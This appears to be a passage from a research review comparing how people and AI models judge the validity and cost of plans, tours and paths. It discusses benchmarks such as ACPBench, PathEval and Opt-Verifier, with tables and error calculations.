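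MacGregor found a more direct sign that drawing and judging work differently. An *indentation* is a place where a tour leaves the convex hull to visit cities inside it before returning to the next city on the hull. When people drew one of two equally good tours, they produced the one with fewer indentations 68% of the time. The same 20 people then saw ten pairs of finished tours, all optimal for their layouts and nearly equal in length, and said which tour in each pair was shorter. They chose the one with fewer indentations 55% of the time, not significantly different from chance. The preference therefore seems to come from how people draw tours, not from a belief that tours with fewer indentations are shorter. But the tours in each pair differed by only one or two indentations, so the test could have missed a weak preference.

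The quality of people's tours also varies more when the map doesn't show the true costs. *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, a conference talk given by Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues in May 2026, described an experiment with 30 problems, each with 50 cities in two colours. Travelling between cities of different colours carried an extra cost that depended on the distance. People's tours cost between 3% and 32% more than the optimum, a much wider range than on ordinary maps. Some people switched between colours only twice per tour, which keeps the extra cost low but can mean long journeys within each colour, while one person averaged 22 switches.

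Baradaran and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge finished tours. When colour changes are penalised, a crossing no longer proves that a tour is suboptimal, because uncrossing it may add a colour change. Results with drawn tours are also weak evidence of how well people would judge plans and schedules, because a list of actions has no crossings or enclosed area.

### Whether people are solving the stated problem

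If people can't tell which of two tours is shorter, it is unclear what they are doing when asked to find the shortest. Carruthers, Stege and Masson (2018), in *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems*, argue that solving a problem requires recognising when one has reached the goal. To recognise a best solution, people would have to know that no better one exists, which is far beyond human working memory except on tiny instances. They must therefore replace the goal with one they can check. On this view, their good results show how well they do on "some other, unknown, task" rather than how well they solve the stated problem.

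Carruthers and colleagues studied 96 students using two problems about networks. In one, a form of vertex cover, the students had to place as few guards as possible so that every hallway of a gallery had a guard at one or both ends. In the other, they had to find the largest group of people who did not know each other. The researchers asked half the students to find the best solution. They asked the other half whether they could meet a target, such as covering the gallery with at most six guards, and the target was always the optimum.

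Students found an optimal solution 77% of the time with a target and 49% of the time without one. With a target, they also made more moves (26 on average, compared with 19) and undid about twice as many. Without a target, 74% of the guard placements had no guard that could simply be removed, but only 41% were optimal. Carruthers and colleagues suggest that many students settled for having no removable guard, an easier goal that they could check one guard at a time.

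MacGregor accepts part of this argument. His volunteers had to compare tours whose difference in length was too small to see, yet they behaved as if the task were possible and relied on crossings and area. He suggests that a goal like "a valid tour with no crossings" may be the kind of substitute Carruthers has in mind. MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod are more optimistic, and list among the findings on human performance that people can judge whether a tour is optimal after a brief look. The 1999 ratings support this only for large gaps, because every suboptimal tour in them was at least 11% longer than the optimal one.

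The experiment with targets also has a simpler explanation, which is that a target gives people information. A student who understands that the aim is to use as few guards as possible may still stop at seven, because nothing shows that six would be enough. Once the student knows that six are enough, it makes sense to undo some moves and keep looking. This would explain both the higher success rate and the extra moves, even if all the students were trying to solve the same problem.

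## How well language models judge plans

A language model that reviews a plan usually has no target to check it against, unlike the students who knew that six guards would be enough. The model can check the plan against the rules, compare it with another plan, or try to work out how short the best plan would be. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but they have tested validity far more than cost, and mostly on models that have since been replaced.

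### GPT-4 as a judge of validity

The first results were poor. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solve 100 Blocksworld problems and check its own answers. One copy of the model wrote a plan, and a second copy judged whether it was valid and explained any faults. The first copy then tried again, until the second approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. The checking program VAL supplied the true verdict on the last plan of each problem:

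| Last plan | Number | GPT-4 accepted | GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| invalid | 45 | 38 | 7 |

GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly and accepted 84% of the invalid ones. The procedure inflates the 84% figure, because an invalid plan that GPT-4 approved ended the loop and counted as an error, while one that it correctly rejected was usually replaced by a new plan in the next round. Suppose a judge catches 80% of invalid plans, and the writer never produces a valid one. The chance that the judge approves an invalid plan within 15 rounds is 1 − 0.8^15, or 96%, so this fairly careful judge would seem to accept almost every invalid plan.

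GPT-4 seemed less likely to accept wrong solutions when it judged a larger set of them. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested it on four problems. The Game of 24 requires the player to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, and graph colouring requires connected points of a network to have different colours. The other two were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, such as an action called "succumb".

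| Problem | Correct verdicts | Invalid solutions accepted | Valid solutions rejected | Score for rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 87.0% | 10.4% | 20.7% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 72.4% | 6.5% | 95.8% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 71.8% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.6% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.4% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every solution, right or wrong. Its accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% it would have scored by always answering "invalid", and Cohen's kappa was only about 0.04.

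The figures in the Blocksworld row are inconsistent. GPT-4 accepted 64 invalid plans and rejected 24 valid ones, which makes 88 errors in 500 and an accuracy of 82%, but the row gives 72%. Perhaps GPT-4 gave no clear verdict on another 53 plans, which would explain the difference. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) warns that unclear verdicts can shift a score considerably, because counting them as "valid" can inflate accuracy and counting them as "invalid" penalises the judge for each one.

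These errors made GPT-4 a poor critic of its own work. When Stechly and colleagues had it check and revise its answers, its success rate rose from 40% to 55% in Blocksworld but fell from 16% to 2% in graph colouring, where it kept discarding correct answers. In the Game of 24, it even rejected some correct expressions after calculating that they equal 24. It evaluated 81.6% of the correct expressions as 24 but accepted only 79.1%.

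### Validity after GPT-4

In ACPBench Hard, Kokel and colleagues require the model to give the position of the first action in a plan that cannot be carried out, a stricter task than accepting or rejecting the plan. Among 14 models available in early 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini did best, with 78%, and GPT-4o reached 62%. The larger o1-preview got only 26%, although it led on six of the other seven tasks. A model that identifies the faulty action but miscounts its position gets no credit.

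Validating a whole plan is much harder than following a single action. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's scores on the multiple-choice version of ACPBench in six domains. On average, the model was right 93% of the time about what one action changes, but only 57% of the time about whether a plan works. All the scores are multiples of ten, so each domain probably had only about ten questions, but the difference is large. To judge a plan, a model has to track the state through every action, and a single mistake can make its verdict wrong.

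Newer models can keep track of the state for a long time, at least when they write the plan themselves. Corrêa and colleagues created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and gave the models no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the original names and 231 when random strings replaced all the names. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks.

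To write a valid plan of several hundred steps, a model has to know which actions are possible at each step. Judging validity takes the same knowledge, so these models are probably far better judges than GPT-4 was. This evidence is indirect, because a model writing a plan can choose moves that are easy to follow, such as putting every block on the table, while a judge has to follow whatever the plan does. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success also varied by domain. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the planning programs solved between 15 and 38, but only 16 in Rovers, where the planner LAMA solved 34.

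*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) still found no clear benefit from self-checking. It compared several ways of making models revise, reflect on or criticise their own work, over 1,800 attempts with four models. None of the prompting strategies was reliably better than just asking for a plan. Adding a critic or a memory of past failures to agents that acted step by step didn't help either. The models included older, smaller ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

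### Choosing the better plan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2.5 in three roles. The models wrote plans, judged single plans and ranked several plans. There were three kinds of task, and only one involved a computed optimum:

- **Courses.** The planner assigns classes to rooms. A plan counts as "optimal" if the rooms are full enough to pass a fixed threshold, even if a better plan exists.
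- **Travel.** The planner writes an itinerary, and the better of two plans is the one that meets more of the requirements.
- **Fitness.** The planner chooses exercises for a simulated user. An optimisation computes how many repetitions of each exercise would please the user most in the time available. A plan's score depends partly on how close it comes to this target, but also on the user's liking for the chosen exercises and on variety.

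When the models compared plans, guessing would have been right half the time. They scored as follows:

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses, easy | 51.3% | 45.8% | 75.3% |
| Courses, medium | 47.3% | 46.5% | 73.8% |
| Courses, hard | 50.3% | 41.8% | 72.5% |
| Fitness | 71.0% | 70.0% | not tested |
| Travel | 55.4% | 58.5% | not tested |

Li and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to write plans but "excel" at comparing them. Claude's results on courses support this, since it solved only one of the 400 hard problems but picked the better plan in almost three-quarters of comparisons. The other two models did no better than guessing on courses and only slightly better on travel.

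The course comparisons also provide little evidence of how well the model judges cost. The candidates were unfinished versions of a correct plan with random changes, and the model had to pick the one closer to the correct plan. It could therefore do well by detecting clashes and missing classes, which valid plans would not have.

The verdicts on single course plans are even harder to interpret. When asked whether a feasible plan was "optimal", GPT-4o was right on 14% of easy problems and 3% of hard ones, while Claude was right on 93% to 98%. Guessing would give 50%. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the plans in this part of the test had the same correct answer, and each model gave almost the same answer every time, which happened to be the correct one for Claude.

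Where no optimum exists, researchers can only compare a model's choices with those of people. *LLM-SAP* (Wang and Zhong, 2023) made this comparison for 24 household dangers, such as a child reaching for a hot pot. Language models wrote plans for a robot helper, and three people ranked them. GPT-4 and Claude 2 then ranked the plans, scoring them on qualities such as safety and people's comfort. Each agreed with the human ranking in 53 of 70 pairs, or 75.7%.

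The two plans in each pair came from the same model, but for one of them the model had extra instructions to think about people's needs and about what might happen next. The human judges preferred that plan in about 83% of pairs, so a rule that always chose it would have agreed with them more often than either of the models judging the plans did.

Agreement was much lower for larger groups. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each matched the human order in 4 of 46 groups of four plans. With groups of six, GPT-4 matched none of 22 and Claude 2 matched one. Some drop is expected, because all six pairs in a group of four have to be right. A judge that gets each pair right 75.7% of the time, independently, would get all six right about 19% of the time. The models were right only 9% of the time, so ranking several plans at once was probably harder for them than comparing two.

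Expert agreement is also a different standard from optimal cost. When a model and an expert disagree about the best way to protect a child, either may be wrong. Delivery plans can be compared by counting their actions, so a model that ranks an eight-action plan above a six-action one that also works is wrong.

### Unnecessary actions and next actions

Two tasks in ACPBench Hard come closer to judging cost. The first, removing unnecessary actions from a plan, is a simple form of action elimination. In early 2025, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 65%, ahead of GPT-4o (54%) and o1-preview (46%). Kokel and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B sometimes wrote a shorter valid plan by doing more than deleting actions from the original. These answers were marked wrong, although a shorter valid plan is the evidence an evaluator needs to reject the original.

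By July 2026, the task had become easy. Huang and colleagues call it "near-trivial" for some open-weight models, all of which have at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), far fewer than the largest models of 2025. This is progress, but the task covers only waste that can be removed by deleting actions. A model could answer every question correctly and still not notice the waste in the two-trip delivery, in which every action is needed.

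The second task was to name the next action of an optimal plan. The best model was o1-preview, with 80%, followed by o1-mini with 64% and GPT-4o with 55%. Kokel and colleagues write that they expected lower scores on such a hard problem. The exception was Grippers, one of the easier domains, which involves carrying balls. There, o1-preview was right only 10% of the time and no large model exceeded 30%.

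If a model has an 80% chance of choosing each action correctly, it will complete a five-action optimal plan without a mistake only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the time. *CostBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reach a goal by calling software tools at the lowest total cost. Most models completed the tasks, but on those that required five steps, every model except GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the optimal sequence less than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's sequences were further from the optimum than those of a simple greedy rule.

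The number of valid plans a model writes doesn't show how close those plans come to the optimum. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, where they think conventional planners still have a decisive advantage. Bohnet and colleagues measured how far plan costs were from the optimum, and Gemini's valid plans were always optimal on some kinds of Blocksworld task but not on others. A model that writes needlessly long plans may well approve such plans from others, although it could be better at comparing two finished plans than at writing one.

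### Estimating the length of the best plan

Someone who knows that the delivery can be done in six actions can reject an eight-action plan without finding the shared trip. A good estimate of the optimal cost would therefore help in judging a single solution. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, can make such estimates.

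They showed the model 20 problems from other domains with their optimal plan lengths. It then rated the difficulty of new problems from 0 to 100. Separately, it saw two new problems at a time and said which one needed the longer optimal plan. For this second method, the researchers ranked the problems by the share of comparisons that each one "won". The table shows how well each ranking matched the true optimal lengths, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

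| Method | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rating from 0 to 100 | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.723 | 0.826 |
| Qwen, comparing two problems | 0.640 | 0.444 | 0.489 | 0.524 |
| Counting unmet goals | 0.764 | 0.969 | 0.673 | 0.802 |
| Planning heuristic | 0.894 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.931 |

The comparisons look much worse than the ratings, but they were at a severe disadvantage because there were so few of them. With 150 comparisons among 120 problems, each problem appeared in only 2.5 on average. Even a model that made no mistakes would produce an unreliable ranking, because a fairly easy problem can be judged harder every time if it is compared only with easier ones.

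A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a problem is harder than a share u of the others, and u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of u is then 1/12. With k random opponents, chance adds a variance of about 1/(6k) to the share of comparisons that the problem wins, or 1/15 for k = 2.5. The best achievable correlation is therefore about

√((1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 1/15)) = 0.75

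The real limit is somewhat lower, because some problems had only one comparison and others were equally hard. Against this limit, 0.524 is a moderate result. Debnath and colleagues expect the score to rise with more comparisons, but didn't run them. The result therefore doesn't show that models are worse at comparing than at rating, and it conflicts with Landesberg's finding that GPT-5 chose better when it compared answers directly.

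The rating of 0.826 is impressive for a model with no training on the task, but it may mostly reflect the size of the problem, since counting the unmet goals gave 0.802. Qwen's ratings were best in Logistics, a delivery domain, although it solved none of 40 problems itself. Counting goals worked even better there, so the model could do well based on the number of packages.

Judging a single plan requires knowing how many actions the delivery needs, for example six or eight. A model can rank a hundred deliveries perfectly by this number and still get the number itself wrong. The test also left out every problem that a simple search couldn't solve within 12 actions, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for longer plans.

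Even the planning heuristic in the last row can't settle the question, because its estimate can be too low or too high and so isn't a lower bound. Like LM-cut, it assumes that actions never make anything false, but it adds up the number of rounds of actions needed to achieve each goal. In the delivery, the truck can reach A and B in the first round, load in the second and unload in the third. Each package counts as 3, which gives the correct total of 6. With three packages and enough room, the heuristic gives 9, although eight actions are enough. With room for only one of two packages, it gives 6, as LM-cut does, although eight actions are needed.

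### Recognising that nothing shorter exists

To accept the six-action delivery as optimal, a judge has to recognise that no plan with five or fewer actions solves the task. Models have been bad at a related task, recognising problems with no solution at all. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* included ten such problems among its 50 and gave models the explicit option of answering "unsolvable". The models recognised these problems in under 10% of attempts. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote out a complete plan.

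The models almost never classified a solvable task as unsolvable, which suggests a bias towards answering that a plan exists. This bias could skew verdicts on cost in either direction. Models might reject optimal plans by wrongly answering that a shorter one exists, or they might accept wasteful plans if the bias comes from a general tendency to accept what the prompt presents without checking it.

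*TandemBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of agents, includes two tasks about plan cost. In one, the model must pick the only optimal plan out of four. If all four are valid and list every step, it can find the answer by counting steps. In the other, the model chooses among three plans and a fourth option, which states that some valid plan takes fewer steps than any of them. Counting identifies the shortest of the three but doesn't show whether a shorter plan exists. To determine that, the model needs either a shorter valid plan or a lower bound that rules one out.

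The second task is scored only on whether the model is right to choose or reject the fourth option, and choosing any of the three plans counts as rejecting it. A model that always chose a plan would therefore be marked right on every question that included an optimal plan, even when it chose the wrong one. If half the questions included an optimal plan, it would score 50% without judging optimality. The score is informative only alongside the model's false-acceptance rate, which is the share of sets without an optimal plan for which it still chose a plan.

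## How well AI models judge routes, tours and schedules

A judge can compare two written plans by counting their steps. When two routes are drawn on a map without distances, the judge has to tell by eye which is longer, as people did in the tour experiments. Researchers have given similar tasks to *vision-language models*, which are language models that also accept images. The most detailed results are for models from 2024, which are now outdated.

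### Pairs of paths through obstacles

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models as Evaluators in Path Planning* (Aghzal, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called PathEval. It gives the model a short scenario and two pictures of the same obstacle field, each with a different path from start to goal. The model must choose the path that better suits the scenario. For example, a large truck needs a path with few sharp turns, while a delivery drone with little fuel needs a short, straight path that keeps clear of buildings.

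In each of the 15 scenarios, the better path depends on some combination of seven measurements: the path's length, its smallest, largest and average distance from the obstacles, the total angle of its turns, its sharpest turn, and its number of turns above 90 degrees. A planning program searched for a random path 30 times in each of 1,150 fields. The researchers paired the paths whose measurements differed most, and used a pair for a scenario only if at least one relevant measurement differed clearly. The final test has 1,050 pairs, 70 for each scenario.

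This is a pairwise comparison of valid paths, but it only partly tests judgement of cost. The planning program looks for any path to the goal, so neither path is proven optimal. Length matters in only seven of the 15 scenarios, and in three of those the longer path is better because the robot has to cover as much ground as possible.

Nine models took the test with the drawings alone, with the drawings and the measurements, and with the measurements alone. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for flat drawings:

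| Model | Drawings | Drawings and measurements | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13b | 50.9% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| InternVL2-40b | 50.6% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7b | 50.5% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7b | 50.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7b | 50.1% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| InternVL2-8b | 48.9% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
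| Llama-3.2-11b | 48.0% | 69.5% | 68.6% |

GPT-4o was the only model that did clearly better than guessing when given the drawings alone. Its score on three-dimensional drawings rose from 62.4% to 89.5% when it had the measurements, so its main difficulty was seeing the paths rather than working out what a truck or a drone needs.

The smaller models had trouble even when they were given the measurements. According to Aghzal and colleagues, one relevant measurement is enough to find the better path in any pair, yet every model except GPT-4o got at least a quarter of the pairs wrong. Some misread the numbers. For example, both LLaVA-NeXT models chose a path for a long bus on the grounds that its turns added up to a smaller angle, but its turns totaled 481 degrees and the other path's totaled 99.

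Four people judged 30 of the flat examples and 30 of the three-dimensional ones. They averaged 83% on the flat examples and 70% on the three-dimensional ones, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 47%. These figures are rough, and two of the four people co-wrote the paper. But even the least accurate person, who had no connection with the work, scored 73% and 60%.

### Choosing by position

Many of the models chose mainly by position. The first path was better in 530 of the 1,050 pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose it only 34 times and LLaVA-NeXT-7b chose it 1,028 times. When the researchers swapped the paths, each model still favored the same position as before. LLaVA-NeXT-7b justified its choices by describing turns and straight sections that were not in the drawings.

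A strong position bias can hide some real ability. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.0%, or 546 correct answers, and chose the first path 34 times. If *a* of those choices were right, 34 − *a* were wrong. The second path was the correct answer 520 times, so GPT-4o-mini correctly chose it 520 − (34 − *a*) times, or 486 + *a*. Its correct answers therefore total 486 + 2*a*, which equals 546 if *a* is 30. This means GPT-4o-mini was right in 30 of the 34 cases in which it went against its bias.

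The same calculation works for GPT-4o, which chose the second path in 772 pairs. It was right 82% of the time when it chose the first path and 61% when it chose the second. Someone relying on such a judge should therefore give more weight to answers that go against its usual preference.

### Which path is shorter

The result closest to a judgement of cost comes from a separate experiment, in which GPT-4o only had to say which of two paths was shorter. Aghzal and colleagues used the pairs from the main test, followed by three new sets of 50 pairs with larger differences. They measured length in grid squares:

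| Average difference in length | Flat drawings | Three-dimensional drawings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (main test) | 58% | 70% |
| 72 | 86% | 91% |
| 91 | 92% | 86% |
| 113 | 94% | 94% |

The paths in the published examples are 138 to 244 squares long. A difference of 20 squares is roughly 8% to 14% of that length, and GPT-4o did only a little better than guessing at this difference on flat drawings. A difference of 72 squares is roughly 30% to 50%, which it could usually detect. The improvement from 58% to 86% is too large to be due to chance, but the later changes could be, because each set has only 50 pairs.

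GPT-4o judged turns with 71% to 76% accuracy on the flat drawings of the main test, better than it judged length. It judged distance from the obstacles no better than guessing. Even with a single rectangular obstacle, it identified the closer of two points in only 77% of cases, the closer of two straight lines in 64% and the closer of two curves in 59%.

GPT-4o also seemed biased toward shorter paths when the scenario called for longer ones. In one scenario, a firefighting robot has to search as much of a building as possible while keeping away from the walls. Aghzal and colleagues report that GPT-4o did particularly badly in this scenario and often chose the shorter path. They suggest that it had learned to look for short routes because people usually ask for them.

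However, the published example for this scenario has the wrong answer. It marks the first path as better, although the second is slightly longer and stays further from the walls, both on average and at its closest point. The answer for a vehicle hiding in a war zone is also reversed. This pair of paths may only be an illustration, because the differences between them are too small to qualify for the test in either scenario. But if the test contained the same mistake, GPT-4o would have lost marks for correct answers.

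### Training a model on 13,500 pairs

Aghzal and colleagues then trained LLaVA-NeXT-7b on another 13,500 pairs. It reached 96% when given the measurements but only 52% from drawings alone. The model could evidently learn which measurements mattered for each scenario, but not how to get them from a picture.

The paper attributes this to the *vision encoder*, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. If two different paths produce almost the same numbers, the model can't tell them apart. Training the encoder as well didn't help, and the score was 51%.

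A memorisation experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained the model on just 50 pairs for 100 passes, then tested it on the same pairs. It got only 72% right. When they added random text to each pair, which made every example distinct, it got all of them right.

Another experiment is less convincing. A simple classifier had to decide whether two encoded pictures showed the same path, and it scored between 50% and 54% with six standard encoders. But the classifier scored each picture separately and added the two scores, while recognising identical pictures requires comparing them. It would therefore probably have failed even with an excellent encoder.

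### Newer tests with drawn routes

In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) also found that models had trouble judging length. They drew several robot paths in different colours on a picture of a room. Models then rated how well each path followed an instruction, such as staying away from a window or taking the shortest route. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL, chose the right path in 71% of 126 navigation problems. It scored 74% on instructions about nearby objects and 64% on instructions about the shape or length of the path.

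One common failure was not recognising the shortest or longest path. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary planning programs solve this kind of problem efficiently. Accuracy was also lower when the model saw and rated each path separately. The researchers suspect it didn't apply the same standard each time, which fits Landesberg's results for GPT-5.

Training helped more here than in PathEval. Training on 98 examples raised accuracy by 10 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of instruction. But the test had only 28 problems, and the largest gains were on instructions about nearby objects, which don't require comparing lengths.

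These models were also old by 2026, the newest dating from 2025. *EgoPathBench* (2026) suggests rapid progress in a related skill. It tests whether models can recognise where it is possible to walk and choose a route from a first-person view. On 50 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.7, close to the human score of 54.2 and well above GPT-5.5's 28.6. In the three route tasks, 67% of its routes were valid and 33% were successful, compared with 70% and 47% for people. With only ten questions per task, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and people could be chance. The models were producing routes, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well they would judge finished ones.

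Models can be less accurate at following a path when a nearby path is similar. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports 99.7% accuracy when the nearby paths looked completely different, but 76.7% when one shared a segment with the path being followed. This may matter for tours, because a good tour and a slightly longer one through the same cities often share most of their connections.

### Scoring drawn tours by eye

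Elhenawy, Abutahoun and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Reasoning and Multi-Agent Approach in Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)*, used GPT-4o to choose among drawn tours without calculating their lengths. Their system has three copies of the model. The first proposes a tour from a map, and the second suggests seven alternatives from a drawing of that tour. The third scores drawings of the alternatives, and the highest-scoring one goes back to the second for another round.

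Another version has no scorer, and the second copy suggests one new tour per round. Both versions improved on the model's first attempt, especially on small problems. The version without the scorer generally did better on small problems with one salesman. The version with the scorer sometimes did better when two or three salesmen shared the towns, for example with 35 towns and two salesmen.

This comparison can't show how good the scorer was, because the two versions also generated different numbers of tours. A direct test would compare the excess cost of the tours the scorer chose with that of tours chosen at random.

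The scorer's instructions combined validity and cost by favoring tours that visited every town, had few crossings, were easy to follow, and started and ended in the right place. In one example with 30 towns, the scores mainly reflected how many towns were missing. The scorer may therefore have helped by rejecting invalid tours, even if it couldn't tell which of two valid tours was shorter. The rule about crossings can also mislead a scorer, as it did most of MacGregor's volunteers.

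Elhenawy and colleagues compared the tours with solutions from a Google program that doesn't guarantee optimality, so the measured gaps are not gaps from the optimum. On small problems with two or three salesmen, GPT-4o's solutions were shorter on average than the program's, which would be impossible if the program had found the shortest ones.

The results show why a system like this needs a way to select tours. In one run without the scorer, the first round shortened the tour from 24.24 to 22.86 units, but later rounds produced tours as long as 24.73. A judge that recognised the best tour by eye would have avoided this 8% increase.

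A program can make the same choice by adding up the distances. In *Eyeballing Combinatorial Problems*, Elhenawy, Abdelhay and colleagues (2024) had a model suggest up to 13 tours from a picture, discarded the invalid ones and kept the one with the shortest calculated length. The median gap from the optimum shrank as the number of suggestions grew. They also propose letting the model decide when to stop by asking it whether the current tour is optimal, but they used a fixed number of rounds.

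### Scoring tours given as text

A model can calculate the length of a tour from text that gives each city's position, without seeing a picture of it. In *Lyria*, Tang, Nuamah and Belle (2025) tested how well a search works when a language model scores the solutions. In their system, the small model Qwen2.5-7B writes 30 solutions to a problem. Over 15 rounds, the system keeps mainly the solutions with the highest scores, combines them and changes some. The problems were ten-city tours, Sudoku puzzles and graph colouring.

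A perfect solution scores 100. A valid tour loses a third of a point for each percent by which it is longer than the optimum, so a tour 30% longer scores 90. When a program's exact scores guided the search, the final solutions averaged 84 across the three kinds of problem. They averaged 51 when Qwen2.5-7B did the scoring and 50 when GPT-4o-mini did. Single attempts by Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44 on a larger set of problems, so a search guided by a model's scores may be only slightly better than no search at all.

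Tang and colleagues combined the results for all three kinds of problem, so it is unclear how much of this drop came from the tours. They also used only ten problems in this comparison. The scoring was harder than comparing two tours, because the formula uses the optimal length, which a judge has to know or estimate, whereas ranking tours requires only their lengths. A current model that can run code could add up ten distances exactly, so the result is better evidence of how much a search depends on its judge than of how well today's models could score tours.

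### Schedules

The evidence on schedules is more limited. The closest test covered so far is Li and colleagues' comparison of course plans, which reveals little about how well models judge cost. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), a systematic review, found that only 10 of 70 applications involved validation. Some of these applications checked solutions to problems such as vehicle routing, and others checked the mathematical description of a problem.

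Routing benchmarks often measure how well models produce solutions. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) describes RoutBench, which uses 1,000 variants of the vehicle-routing problem to test whether automatic solvers can interpret complicated rules and produce valid routes. HeuriGym, also covered in the survey, assesses the solution methods that models write. A high score on either benchmark wouldn't show that a model can recognise which of two valid solutions has the lower cost.

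For a job shop, listing the finishing times would probably help a model at least as much as the measurements did in PathEval.

### Asking whether a solution is optimal

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model directly whether a solution is optimal, meaning that it obeys all the rules and no better one exists. Several copies of GPT-4o-mini turn a problem described in words into a mathematical formulation. A conventional solver then finds the best solution to that formulation, and one copy of the model explains the solution in plain language. Another copy compares the explanation with the original problem and judges whether the solution is optimal.

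Here the model judges a single solution that a solver has already optimised. If the solver worked correctly, the answer should be "no" only when the formulation doesn't match the original problem. In one example, the system had to decide which warehouses to open, but the formulation omitted the rule that closed warehouses can't supply customers. The model pointed out that the solver's solution used two closed warehouses, so it was checking validity, not cost.

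Liu and colleagues tested this step on 30 correct formulations and 270 that they had damaged by deleting or changing parts. They report a precision (the share of the model's rejections that were justified) of 93% on easy problems, 91% on medium ones and 86% on hard ones. But 90% of the formulations at each level were wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have had a precision of 90%.

They also tested the model on mistakes that language models had actually made. It detected 79% of the errors in constraints and 94% of the errors in the objective, the quantity to be minimised or maximised. The 94% figure comes closer to measuring how well the model judges cost, because a wrong objective can lead to a valid solution that costs too much. However, the explanation came from a copy of the model that had seen the formulation, so its wording may have revealed the mistake. The model could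 then answer correctly without considering whether a cheaper solution existed. Researchers could test whether it can recognise when a cheaper solution exists by asking the same question but replacing the solver's output with valid solutions to the original problem, half of them optimal and half not.

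## How accuracy changes with problem size and cost gap

An evaluator that can pick the shorter of two ten-city tours may fail with tours of a hundred cities, possibly because there is more to read and add up. The percentage gap may also be smaller, since the same detour adds proportionally less to a longer tour. The number of possible tours grows from 60 for six cities to about 240 million for 13, and any of them might be better. A trained network may also never have seen a problem of that size.

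The number of possible solutions affects accuracy mainly when the evaluator judges a single solution. When it compares two tours, it can ignore all the others, so its accuracy doesn't necessarily fall on larger problems.

### What reading errors alone would do

A simple model shows how size and gap interact in a pairwise comparison. Suppose an evaluator estimates the lengths of two tours through n cities. Each tour has n edges, with an average length of 1. The evaluator misjudges each edge by a random amount, which averages zero and has a standard deviation (its typical size) of s. If the errors are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

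1. The error in the total length of one tour has a variance of n × s².
2. The error in the difference between the two totals has a variance of 2n × s², so its standard deviation is s × √(2n).
3. If the tours really differ by D, the evaluator picks the shorter one unless this error exceeds D in the wrong direction.

This gives

accuracy = Φ(D ÷ (s × √(2n)))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed error is less than x standard deviations above its mean. If s is a tenth of an edge, the results are:

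| Cities | Tours differ by 2% | Tours differ by half an edge |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | 92% | 64% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 57% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not measurements. When the gap is a fixed percentage, the difference between the tours grows in proportion to n but the error grows only with √n, so larger tours are easier to compare. For example, a 2% gap at 25 cities and a 1% gap at 100 cities both give 76% accuracy. When the difference is a fixed length, larger tours are harder to compare because the error still grows with √n.

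The results also depend on whether errors scale with edge length. The table assumes they do, but adding cities to a map of the same size makes the edges shorter. For random cities, the length of the optimal tour grows with √n, so the edges are about half as long with 100 cities as with 25. If the evaluator still misjudges each edge by the same number of millimetres, its error with 100 cities is a fifth of an edge's length, and its accuracy at a 2% gap is 76% for both sizes.

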